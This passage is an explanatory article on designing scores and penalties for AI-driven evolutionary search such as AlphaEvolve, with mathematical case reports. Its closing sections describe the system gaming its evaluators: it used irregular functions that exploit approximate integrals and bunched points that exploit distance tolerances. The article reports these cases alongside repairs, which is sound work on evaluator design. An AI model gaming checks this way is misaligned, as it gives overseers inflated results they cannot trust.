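With w = 0.9, program A stays ahead. With w = 3, program B overtakes it despite winning fewer matches, and the search would start to give up wins for points. These two programs only change places at w = 2, so a designer who tested a weight of 1.5 on them would see nothing wrong. The limit of 1 prevents such reversals for every pair of programs and requires no knowledge of the game.

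In general, the partial credit must be worth less than the smallest possible difference in the main score, which depends on the score's units. If the main score is the share of ten matches won, one win is worth 0.1, so w must be below 0.1.

The same Google Cloud page also recommends dividing each metric by its initial value before applying weights, so that every metric starts at 1.0. The share of points can then outweigh a win instead of only breaking ties. Suppose program A is the starting program. One win is now worth 1/4 = 0.25, while a full share of points is worth 1/0.4 = 2.5. With w = 0.9, program A scores 1.9 and program B scores 0.75 + 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.78, so the search would replace its starting program with one that wins less often. To keep the share of points as a tie-breaker after this normalisation, w has to be below 0.25/2.5 = 0.1.

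Some main scores, such as the length of a container, can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no fixed weight is safe for every pair of candidates. The designer can instead compare candidates on the main score first and use the partial credit only to break exact ties, though these may be rare. Rounding the main score creates more ties but hides improvements smaller than the rounding step.

A tie-breaker that obeys the rule can still mislead the search. If the main score is Needle and the partial credit is 0.9 times the share of zeros, the solution scores 1 and no other string scores more than 0.9. But this ranks the strings in the same order as Trap, and the search takes about 2 × 10^44 steps. The weight preserves the original goal, but the speed of the search depends on what the partial credit measures. For this reason, Google Cloud also asks users to make sure the added signal rises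 with the true objective.

In other projects, goals such as accuracy and running time compete, and neither always takes priority. The weights are then part of the true objective, because they set how much accuracy to give up to save one millisecond. Google Cloud advises users to add weighted terms, as in w₁A − w₂L − w₃M, where A is the quantity to raise and L and M are quantities to reduce, and to avoid ratios such as A/(L × M). A ratio reacts strongly when L or M is close to zero. Cutting L from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the ratio, just as cutting it from 2 to 1 does, while the weighted sum rewards the larger cut a hundred times as much.

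If experts can compare two results but cannot write a formula for scoring them, the guide suggests showing them pairs, recording which result they prefer, and fitting a statistical model to their choices. The search can then use the model to score every candidate. However, the model only estimates the experts' judgement, and the search may find candidates unlike any they compared.

### Exact and inexact penalties

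A penalty has to outweigh whatever a candidate can gain by breaking the constraint. A simple packing problem shows when it does. The task is to fit two intervals of length 1 into the shortest possible container without overlap, and the optimal length is 2.

Let x be the distance between the left ends of the intervals, with x between 0 and 1. The container then has length 1 + x, and the overlap is v = 1 − x. The length is therefore 2 − v, so each unit of overlap shortens the container by one unit. The score is a loss, so the search tries to lower it.

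With a linear penalty of weight w, the loss is

2 − v + wv = 2 + (w − 1)v.

If w is above 1, any overlap raises the loss, and the best candidate is the true optimum with v = 0. If w is below 1, overlap lowers the loss, and the best candidate has one interval exactly on top of the other. If w = 1, the loss is 2 for any amount of overlap.

With a squared penalty, the loss is

2 − v + wv².

The slope of the loss with respect to v is −1 + 2wv, which is zero at v = 1/(2w). For any w above 1/2, this is the lowest point, and the loss there is 2 − 1/(4w). An invalid packing therefore beats the true optimum of 2 by 1/(4w), however large w is.

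| Weight w | Linear penalty: overlap of the best candidate | Linear penalty: its loss | Squared penalty: overlap of the best candidate | Squared penalty: its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.975 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0.0005 | 1.99975 |

The squared penalty fails because squaring makes a small violation much smaller. An overlap of 0.001 shortens the length by 0.001 but adds only a millionth of w to the loss. A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight makes the true optimum the best candidate, and *inexact* otherwise. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea of exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

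The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the threshold for more general problems. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is relaxed. Under standard conditions, a linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the largest multiplier. In the packing problem the multiplier is 1, because one unit of permitted overlap saves one unit of length. The chapter also shows that no smooth penalty can be exact in general, because its slope is zero where the violation is zero, and the objective's slope there is usually nonzero.

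This guarantee rules out better invalid candidates near the solution, but not far from it. In one of the chapter's examples, the objective contains the term −5x² and the constraint is x = 1. As x grows, −5x² eventually falls faster than a linear penalty of any weight rises, so the penalised loss has no minimum. Designers can avoid this by limiting the range of candidates the search may propose.

Exact penalties also have practical drawbacks. The threshold is usually unknown, and a weight far above it makes the loss hard to minimise. A common approach is to start with a low weight and raise it whenever the best candidate breaks a constraint. *Nonsmooth Exact Penalty Methods for Equality-Constrained Optimization* (Diouane, Gollier and Orban, 2026) states that an exact penalty needs only a finite number of increases if Lagrange multipliers exist, but that researchers in smooth optimisation tend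 to avoid such penalties. The linear penalty has a sharp corner at zero violation, which causes trouble for methods that follow slopes. This doesn't affect an evolutionary search that only compares scores, though it might affect an optimiser inside an evolved program.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends substantially raising the penalty weight when a search ignores a constraint. This can remove the violation completely if the penalty is linear, but only shrinks it if the penalty is squared. With a squared penalty, reducing the overlap in the packing problem to a billionth would take a weight of 500 million.

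The chapter's alternative is the *augmented Lagrangian*, which combines a squared penalty with a linear term based on an estimate of the multiplier. With an estimate of 0.8, the loss for the two intervals becomes 2 − v + 0.8v + wv². The remaining overlap falls by a factor of five, from 1/(2w) to 0.1/w. Better estimates reduce it further without increasing the weight w.

Squared penalties don't cause this problem when zero violation is the only aim. If the container has a fixed length of 2 and the question is only whether both intervals fit, the loss is just wv², which is zero exactly when the overlap v is zero, for any positive weight w. Many yes-or-no problems in mathematics have this form, because the task is to find an object that breaks no rule. The evaluator still has to check that the violation is exactly zero, since an overlap of 0.00001 with w = 1 gives a loss of only 10^−10, which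 is easy to mistake for zero.

Squaring the violations is also safe when they are whole numbers. In the triangle-free graph problem, a linear penalty per triangle is exact for any weight above 1, by the same edge-deletion argument as for a weight of 2. Squaring the triangle count never weakens this penalty, because the square of a whole number is never smaller than the number itself.

### Hard gate or soft penalty

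In 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, who write and run their own evaluators (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). In the official guide, Google Cloud gives them conflicting advice on scoring wrong answers, recommending both a hard gate on correctness and partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four of five tests. The page that recommends partial credit isn't fully consistent either, because Google Cloud also suggests there that a score of −10,000 or −100,000 is an effective penalty for programs that fail the correctness tests.

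The two recommendations might be compatible if the search used a graded score to choose the parents of new programs and the gate to decide which programs count as results. In AlphaEvolve, every program joins the selection pool once it has a score, and users can later list the programs and sort them by any metric, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. A user could therefore let partly correct programs act as parents and, at the end, keep only the programs that pass every test.

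With this division, no program that fails a test can become a result, but the search may still produce no results. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed plus 0.5 times the share of running time saved. A correct program that saves no time scores 1.0. A program that immediately returns a stored answer, passes four of the five tests and saves 99% of the time scores 0.8 + 0.495 = 1.295. The search would favor this incorrect program as a parent. Repairing it to pass the fifth test would lower its score to 1.0 if the repair used up the saved time. The search could therefore use its whole budget on fast, incorrect programs that the gate would then reject.

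The tie-breaker rule therefore applies to the graded score too. One test out of five is worth 0.2, so the weight on speed must be below 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, the wrong program scores 0.899 and ranks below the correct one. With 100 tests, the limit would drop to 0.01, and speed would hardly affect the score.

Scoring in stages, as in Google Cloud's evaluation harness, avoids this limit, because a wrong program gains nothing from being fast if the evaluator never measures its speed. The designer still has to place every correct program above every wrong one, and the guide's own examples do not do this if a user combines them literally. One page suggests −latency_ms as the score for speed, so a correct program that takes 42 milliseconds gets −42, far below the 0.8 for a program that fails a test. Either of these changes would restore the order:

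- A correct program scores 1 + 1/(1 + latency), which is always above 1, and a wrong program scores the share of tests it passes.
- A correct program scores −latency, and a wrong program scores −10,000 times the share of tests it fails. Four passes out of five give −2,000, which is below any correct program that takes less than two seconds.

The second formula also reconciles the large penalty with partial credit, because programs that fail fewer tests lose less.

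The problem returns when the evaluator sends AlphaEvolve several separate metrics. The system then keeps the best program for each metric and can draw parents from the *Pareto frontier*, the set of programs for which no other program is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A program that returns a wrong answer instantly is the fastest, so it stays on the frontier however many tests it fails. The harness page assigns broken code "zero-valued performance scores", but on a scale where 42 milliseconds counts as −42, zero is the best possible score. Wrong programs need a worse value on every metric than any correct program.

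So the two recommendations are compatible if the graded score already ranks correct programs first. But once a search that keeps only the best parent has found a correct program, it rejects every wrong one, just as it would with a hard gate. If the route to a much better program runs through wrong ones, the search faces the same gap as in Jump. A search that also picks some lower-ranked parents may still cross it.

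An exact penalty handles such gaps better because it only guarantees that no invalid candidate outranks the best valid one. In the triangle problem, a graph with 101 edges and ten triangles scores 81, so it outranks a typical triangle-free graph with 66 edges but not the best one. The search can move through such invalid graphs, and a gate on the final results removes any that remain.

An exact penalty suits constructions where the designer knows how much a repair can lower the score. Deleting an edge lowers it by one point, and separating two overlapping intervals lowers it by at most the length of the overlap, so the designer can set a penalty weight that exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. For a program that fails a test, nobody knows in advance how much running time a correct version will need, so scoring in stages is safer for code.

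## Case reports: yes-or-no problems in mathematics given graded scores

Many open problems in mathematics ask whether an object with certain properties exists. A solved-or-not score rates all failed attempts equally, so it can't guide a search toward a solution, and whoever sets up the problem must invent a graded score. Georgiev and colleagues describe dozens of attempts to design such scores in their study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems and matched it on 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short.

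The team reported every problem it tried, even those it attempted only briefly, but it used only one score for most of them. In its controlled experiments, the team varied the number of parallel threads and the LLM on a single problem, but never the score. A success therefore shows that a score was good enough for that problem, with that prompt, LLM and budget, but another score might have worked as well or better. A failure on an open problem is harder to interpret, because the object sought may not exist.

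### Earlier designs

When a conjecture states an inequality, a search can score each object by how close it comes to breaking it. Adam Zsolt Wagner, later a member of the AlphaEvolve team, took this approach to graphs in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021). One of the conjectures says that every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which vertices are joined, and μ is the largest number of edges no two of which share a vertex. The score is the right side minus the left side, so any positive score refutes the conjecture. A star, in which one hub is joined to all the other vertices, scores exactly 0. Joining the hubs of two stars, each with eight outer vertices, to one extra vertex gives a graph with 19 vertices, λ = √10 and μ = 2. This graph scores about 0.08.

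*A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) explains that Wagner's program goes through all n(n − 1)/2 possible edges of a graph in a fixed order, and a neural network decides whether to include each one. A graph with 19 vertices takes 171 decisions. The program builds a batch of graphs, keeps those with the highest scores and trains the network to imitate the decisions that produced them. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) notes that the network quickly learns that tree-like graphs score best, and that the same method refuted several other conjectures. A solved-or-not score could not have shown the network that trees were promising before it found a counterexample. The training method is simple, however, and *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) says that it usually works well only on tasks that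 do not require a complex strategy with many steps.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system for finding matrix multiplication algorithms that had to score unfinished candidates. The system starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole matrix product. Each step subtracts a piece that corresponds to one scalar multiplication, and the algorithm is complete when only zeros remain. The system loses one point per step, so shorter algorithms score higher. If it reaches the step limit before the array is all zeros, it also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of multiplications needed to clear the rest.

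Suppose an attempt reaches the limit of 50 steps, and five more multiplications would reduce the remainder to zero. It scores −55, the same as the correct algorithm that those five multiplications would complete. An unfinished attempt therefore cannot outrank the best finished one, and attempts that leave less work score higher.

Charton and colleagues also used PatternBoost, the method from the triangle problem, to find a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years. However, they report that the method's performance varied between problems.

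### Measuring distance from a solution

One problem in the AlphaEvolve study is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. An obvious score is the number of touching pairs, out of 21, with minus infinity if any two cylinders overlap. But two randomly placed cylinders almost never touch exactly, so nearly every arrangement without an overlap would score 0.

Two such cylinders touch when their central axes are exactly 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore minimised the loss

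sum over all pairs of (2 − distance between the axes)².

The loss is zero only when every pair touches. A pair with axes 2.1 apart adds 0.01, and so does an overlapping pair with axes 1.9 apart. Under the count, the first pair would earn no credit and the second would disqualify the whole arrangement, but with the loss the search can detect that both pairs are nearly right. Squaring the errors does no harm because the only aim is to reduce them to zero.

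In two hours, AlphaEvolve reached a loss of about 10^−23, so the distance between every pair of axes was correct to within a few trillionths. Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai had already proved that seven cylinders can all touch each other, so AlphaEvolve rediscovered a known answer. Their calculations took about four months of processor time for one arrangement and one month for another, but they produced a proof, whereas a small loss does not prove that an exact solution exists.

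With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the loss below 0.003. Spread evenly over the 28 pairs, this is an error of about 0.01 per pair. A score that counted the pairs whose distance was within 0.02 of the correct value would have given such an arrangement full marks. A possible reason the search stopped there is that the 28 pairs impose 28 conditions, but the positions of eight cylinders depend on only 26 free numbers once one cylinder is fixed. Seven cylinders have 22 free numbers and only 21 conditions. Georgiev and colleagues take AlphaEvolve's result as a hint that seven is the maximum.

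They also cite this problem as evidence that continuous scores can guide a search better than discrete ones, and write that the distance-based loss gave "a more successful and faster optimization process". But they report no results for the count, which they describe only as a score they "could have" used.

The kissing number is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping each other. The previous record in 11 dimensions was 592. A score that counted correctly placed spheres would stay at 592 until the search beat the record. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres in advance, which turned the task into a yes-or-no question. They placed every centre at distance 2 from the origin, so each sphere touched the central one. The loss was the sum of the overlaps, 2 − d, over all pairs of centres whose distance d was less than 2.

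With this loss, AlphaEvolve raised the record to 593. The best proven upper limit is 868, so the true number may be much higher. Rounding in computer arithmetic often prevents the loss from reaching exactly zero, so the team aimed for a loss below about 10^−20, which was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

Another loss came from an algebraic identity. A spherical t-design is a finite set of points on a sphere such that, for every polynomial of degree at most t, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. Testing every polynomial separately is impossible, but it is enough to check that each function in a finite list, called spherical harmonics, sums to zero over the points. Georgiev and colleagues used the total of the squares of these sums as the loss. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the points form a design.

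AlphaEvolve found candidate designs on the ordinary sphere with 198 points for t = 19 and 234 points for t = 21, both smaller than the designs in the literature. The team accepted any set with an error below 10^−8 and left it to later work to prove that exact designs exist nearby. These results are therefore less certain than the kissing number record.

Packing problems also have a quantity to minimise. One task was to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The loss was the side length of the larger hexagon plus the total area of overlap between the small ones. AlphaEvolve improved the best known side lengths to 3.931 for 11 hexagons and 3.942 for 12. It used the same type of loss to pack 11 unit cubes into a cube with sides of about 2.895, down from the previous record of about 2.912.

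Georgiev and colleagues say they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal packing could contain an overlap, as with an exact penalty. But overlap area can be a weak penalty when a corner pushes into an edge. If a hexagon's corner crosses an edge by 0.001 units, the overlap is less than two millionths of a square unit, and the container might shrink by more than that. The finished packing therefore needs a separate check for overlaps.

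For a similar problem, the team used a hard gate. The task was to place n squares inside a unit square to maximize the sum of their side lengths, and any arrangement with overlapping squares scored minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for seven values of n between 10 and 50, but not for some larger values of n. A soft penalty might have helped, but the team did not try one for comparison, and the larger problems may have been harder.

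### When a positive score proves validity

In Erdős's squarefree problem, the aim is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N so that ab + 1 is never square-free for any chosen a and b, including when a and b are the same number. A number is square-free if no perfect square above 1 divides it. For example, 50 is not square-free because 25 divides it. The score for a chosen set A is

|A|/N − (number of pairs for which ab + 1 is square-free).

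The first term is the share of numbers in the set, which is at most 1. Each bad pair subtracts 1, so a set with any bad pairs scores at most 0. A nonempty valid set has no deductions and scores above 0. A positive score therefore proves that the set is valid, and a negative score still indicates how many bad pairs remain.

The paper's text describes the penalty as the number of pairs for which ab + 1 is "not square-free". This must be a slip, because it reverses the problem. For N = 100, the set 7, 32, 57, 82 is valid. Its members all leave remainder 7 when divided by 25, so ab + 1 is always divisible by 25, just as 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is. The intended formula gives this set a score of 4/100 = 0.04. The formula as worded would subtract 1 for each of the ten pairs and give it −9.96, while the invalid set containing only the number 1 would score 0.01.

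AlphaEvolve easily found the general form of this set, which Erdős had conjectured to be essentially the best, but found nothing better. Shortly before the team finished its paper, another researcher proved that no larger set exists once N is large enough, so for such N there was nothing better to find.

In another case, a score that stayed below its expected value revealed a mistake by the mathematicians. The problem was to find which pairs of coefficients (α, β) make a certain inequality between the zeros and critical points of a polynomial hold for every polynomial whose zeros sum to zero. Each polynomial that AlphaEvolve proposed could rule out some pairs, and the score was minus the area of the region that remained. The team expected this region to shrink to one it had already worked out. When the region stayed slightly larger, the team realised that it had overlooked a consequence of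 the zeros summing to zero. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved the two corrected inequalities.

### Graded scores that did not lead to a solution

The Erdős discrepancy problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s that stays balanced. Each spacing d gives a running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on. The discrepancy is the largest absolute value that any of these totals reaches. The longest sequence with a discrepancy of at most 2 has 1,160 terms.

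The score was the number of signs before the sequence first broke the limit, plus a fraction based on how many of the sums ending at the next position broke it. The fraction was a tie-breaker intended to help the search get past the first failure. In the first experiment, AlphaEvolve reached 200 signs before progress slowed.

Georgiev and colleagues do not explain the stall, but a smaller version of the problem shows how this kind of score can mislead a search. If the limit is 1 instead of 2, the longest valid sequence has 11 signs. The sequences + − + + and + − − − both break the limit at the fourth sign, so both have a valid length of 3. Three sums end at the fourth position: all four signs, every second sign, and the fourth sign alone. One of these sums breaks the limit in + − + + and two do in + − − −, so a fraction that rewards fewer failures ranks + − + + higher. But no fourth sign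 can validly follow + − +, whereas changing the last sign of + − − − gives + − − +, which can be extended to all 11 signs. This happens even though the fraction follows the rule for tie-breakers and never outweighs an extra valid sign.

The main part of the score, like LeadingOnes, gives credit for everything before the first error. But unlike in LeadingOnes, where every correct start leads to the solution, a long valid start here can be impossible to extend. The search may then have to change an early sign and lose most of its score.

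The Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture says that every graph in which each vertex has at least three edges contains a cycle whose length is a power of 2, such as 4, 8 or 16. The score subtracted a penalty if a vertex had too few edges, and also subtracted a weighted count of the cycles with these lengths. A graph that met the edge requirement and scored 0 would have been a counterexample. The evaluator also deleted edges between vertices that both had more than three edges, which can remove cycles but never create them. AlphaEvolve developed its own rules for the order of these deletions, and they worked much better than the evaluator's simple procedure. It found no counterexample among graphs with up to 40 vertices. This does not show that the score was bad, because the conjecture may be true.

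A low count of violations can also make a solution seem closer than it is. The happy ending problem asks how many points in the plane, with no three on a line, guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon. Mathematicians can place 2^(k−2) points without creating one. AlphaEvolve tried to do the same with one more point, and its loss was the number of convex k-sided polygons. For every k up to 8, it found an arrangement with exactly one. For k = 4, 5 and 6, this is the best possible result, because mathematicians have proved that at least one such polygon always exists. The same may be true for 7 and 8, and the loss can't be used to tell whether it is. Yet a loss of 1 looks very close to success when k = 8, because there are about five billion ways to choose eight of the 65 points.

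Some conjectures set a bound that known examples reach exactly, and a search tends to stop at those examples. Sidorenko's conjecture says roughly that, among large graphs with the same density of edges, random graphs contain the fewest copies of any given bipartite graph (one whose vertices split into two groups, with edges only between the groups). The smallest open case is a bipartite graph with 15 edges. If the large graph has a share p of all possible edges, the conjectured minimum density of copies is p^15, and a constant edge probability reaches it exactly. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a function that assigns edge probabilities and gives a lower density. They penalized functions that were close to constant, but found no counterexample.

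They did the same for Borcea's conjecture about polynomials. In the version they studied, the zeros lie at an average distance of at most 1 from the origin, and the conjecture is that every zero then has a critical point within distance 1. The polynomial z³ − 3z² meets this bound exactly. Its zeros are 0, 0 and 3, at an average distance of 1 from the origin, and its critical points are 0 and 2, so the zero at 3 is exactly 1 away from the nearest critical point. AlphaEvolve kept proposing polynomials of this and one other known type. The team tried several penalties for similarity to these types but again found no counterexample.

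These penalties differ from a penalty for overlap because the known examples break no rule. The team used the penalties to push the search away from a peak it had already explored. But a counterexample close to the known examples would also lose points, and the search might discard it. One precaution is to test every candidate against the original inequality, without the penalty, and save any that breaks it, so that the penalty affects only where the search goes next.

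### Information in the prompt

In several experiments, a hint in the prompt improved the results without any reported change to the score. One was the finite-geometry experiment mentioned earlier, on Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with q elements, so the plane has q² points. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

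When q is the square of a prime, a known construction leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q log q points. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. When told that the better size was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small constant times q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known size. This hint may have helped the LLM recall published constructions or discouraged it from making small adjustments to a poor one, but the experiment does not show which.

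Other hints contained more information:

| Problem | Hint | Without the hint | With the hint | Best result by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence with discrepancy 2 | Try a multiplicative or nearly multiplicative sequence | 200 | 380 | 1,160 |
| Small sets whose differences cover every number from 1 to n (lower is better) | Code for a known family, Singer difference sets | No improvement on 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.6571 |
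| Lower bound for the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, using a general construction | Ideas from an earlier construction | 1.5 | About 1.533 | 1.5675 (exact value) |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | Expected symmetry, and most points near the edge | Not reported | 112 | 110 |

The last row continues the work on PatternBoost. Charton and colleagues had found 110 points and guessed that 112 were possible, but months of attempts had not produced them. AlphaEvolve found all 112 after a few days. It had a hint based on the earlier constructions, so the result does not show that AlphaEvolve would have beaten PatternBoost without that work.

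Georgiev and colleagues write that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts. They do not report enough repeated runs to measure the effect of each hint, but the Nikodym case shows that a run can stall for reasons other than the score, so a designer can try a hint before rewriting the score.

Hints also narrow the search. In the discrepancy problem, a sequence is multiplicative if the sign at position nm is the product of the signs at n and m whenever n and m have no common factor. The longest such sequence with discrepancy 2 has 344 signs. AlphaEvolve's sequence of 380 signs was therefore not strictly multiplicative, and a search that followed the hint exactly could not have reached the optimum of 1,160.

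### Averaging over many instances

Mathematicians usually want a construction that works for every size, but an evaluator can test only particular sizes. If it tests only one, a program can score well by producing an object that follows no general pattern. Georgiev and colleagues therefore tested each program on many sizes and used the average result as its score.

They did this for Nikodym sets and for the related Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve had to produce a set for each of many large primes p, and the evaluator averaged the sizes after normalising them. Without normalisation, the largest primes would dominate the average. The best three-dimensional Kakeya sets have about p³/4 points, which is roughly 330 for p = 11 and 258,000 for p = 101. The search found a construction that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, with a size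 of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

This slightly improved the best known formula. The average score covered only the tested primes, so the general claim needed a proof. The team used Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to prove such formulas, and in one case used AlphaProof to turn the proof into one that Lean could check.

The choice of test sizes determines how general the result is. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The loss was the number of tiles plus a penalty. The penalty was infinite if any tiles overlapped. Otherwise, it was the sum, over all rows and columns, of the difference between the number of uncovered squares and one. For n = 2025, an easy construction uses 4,048 tiles, while the minimum is 2,112.

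The prompt asked for a construction for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 2025 = 45². AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for perfect squares. On other values of n, the program whose results the team plotted was only sometimes optimal. The search did not favor programs that did better on those values, because they did not count toward the score.

Even testing a wide range of sizes can be misleading if the pattern changes very slowly with size. In a sum-product problem, AlphaEvolve had to choose a set of about √p numbers modulo a prime p with both few distinct sums and few distinct products. The evaluator took the larger count, expressed it as a power of the size of the set, and averaged the exponent over several primes. Known constructions give an exponent of 3/2. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets with slightly lower exponents, which looked like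 an improvement. The team concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear as they grew, because it depended on a log log N term, where N is the size of the set. That term is about 2.3 for these sets and only about 5.4 for a set of 10^100 numbers, so testing larger primes would not have exposed the problem.

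## Case reports: high scores that did not solve the problem

In the sum-product problem, the score was correct for the sets it measured, and only the conclusion about larger sets was wrong. In other experiments, the evaluator gave high scores to candidates that did not deserve them. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". Their coauthor Terence Tao writes in the blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's verification code. Neither source includes a count of how often this happened. People usually noticed the known cases because a score beat a proven limit or the winning object looked wrong, so other cases may have gone unnoticed.

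| Gap in the score | Task | What scored high | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator approximates an integral | Find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself | Highly irregular functions | Allow only step functions with fixed steps (suggested, but not tried on this task) |
| Nearly equal distances count as equal | Find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance | Vertices bunched at almost the same point | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
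| The evaluator makes a false assumption about values between data points | Find the fewest triangles for every density of edges | Graphs chosen so that lines between them cut below the true curve | Use a bound that holds between the points |
| The score leaves out part of the aim | Find a rule that pairs up two sets and explains why they are equally large | Programs that list or search the sets | Explicit bans, an LLM judge and inspection by an expert |
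| The evaluator tests only small sizes | Find sets with few sums and few products | A construction that is good only for small sets | Analyse the construction mathematically |

### Approximate integrals

The first problem the AlphaEvolve team attempted asks for a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift t from 0 to 1. For a non-negative function, the score is the smallest value of

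∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

over these shifts, divided by the square of the integral of f. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the system always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the integration method. They do not describe these functions, but a row of narrow spikes shows how such an exploit can work. Suppose the evaluator tests only the shifts 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the candidate has 20 equal spikes of width 0.01, spaced 0.1 apart. At every tested shift, at least ten spikes land exactly on other spikes. The computed score is 2.5, about six times the proven maximum, and narrower spikes would score even higher. The true score is 0, because no spikes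 overlap at a shift of 0.05.

For another attempt, the team suggests using search mode and allowing only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. This restriction lets the evaluator compute the overlap exactly. When one block slides across another of the same width, their overlap grows at a constant rate until they coincide, then shrinks at the same rate. If every step has width h, the total overlap is a sum of such block overlaps, so its slope can change only where the shift is a multiple of h. Between these shifts the total is linear, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends. The evaluator can therefore find the maximum and minimum by checking every multiple of h and the two ends of the range.

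The team used step functions on a related problem from additive combinatorics, the study of sums of sets of numbers. Here f is a non-negative function that is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its *autoconvolution* at t is ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx, which measures the overlap of f with a reflected and shifted copy of itself. The loss is the maximum of the autoconvolution divided by the square of the integral of f. Mathematicians want to know how low this loss can go, and the loss of any such function is an upper bound on the answer.

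With two steps of width 1/4, the evaluator has to check only five values of t:

| t | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconvolution, both heights 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Autoconvolution, heights 2 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the second row, the left step fully overlaps itself at t = −1/4, which gives 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1. At t = 0 the two steps overlap each other, which gives 2 × 1 × 1/4 twice, for a total of 1. At t = 1/4 the right step overlaps itself, which gives 1/4. The maximum is therefore 1. The integral of f is 2/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the loss is 1/(9/16) = 16/9, or about 1.778. The constant function has a maximum of 1/2 and an integral of 1/2, so its loss is 2. For two equal-width steps, a height ratio of 2 to 1 is best, because any other ratio makes one of the two peaks higher relative to the square of the integral.

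An evaluator that sampled the autoconvolution at the wrong points could reverse this ranking. The constant function's autoconvolution is 0.4 at both t = −0.1 and t = 0.1. If the evaluator checked these points but skipped t = 0, it would report a loss of 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and the constant function would appear to beat the two-step function.

More steps allow lower losses. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best possible. Ten steps are enough to beat it. The record before the AlphaEvolve study was 1.50992. After the team told AlphaEvolve about an optimisation method from the literature, it lowered the record to 1.5032. Damek Davis later tried various other optimisation methods and did not improve on this. The best proven lower bound is 1.28, so better functions may still exist.

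Georgiev and colleagues report that step functions improved every earlier bound they tried to beat in this group of problems. In one case, AlphaEvolve used a step function with 50,000 steps to raise a lower bound to 0.961, compared with about 0.902 from a rival method. They did not return to the first problem, so this fix remains untested there.

When a problem doesn't allow such a restriction, the evaluator can instead give credit only for what is guaranteed. Tao describes this approach for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. A candidate consists of a shape and its positions at a finite number of times. If the evaluator checked only those positions, part of the sofa could pass through a wall at some time in between. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor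 throughout. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the optimal shape, known as Gerver's sofa, and found new designs for variants such as a three-dimensional sofa.

The search can control the approximation if the score allows for the error this might cause. Tao found that this worked on problems about integrals, where AlphaEvolve chose its own grid for the calculation. Another option is to run a slower, exact evaluator alongside a fast approximate one.

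### Distances that are almost equal

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Computers usually store coordinates with rounding errors, so the team's first evaluator accepted distances that were equal to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve quickly placed many of the points in almost the same location.

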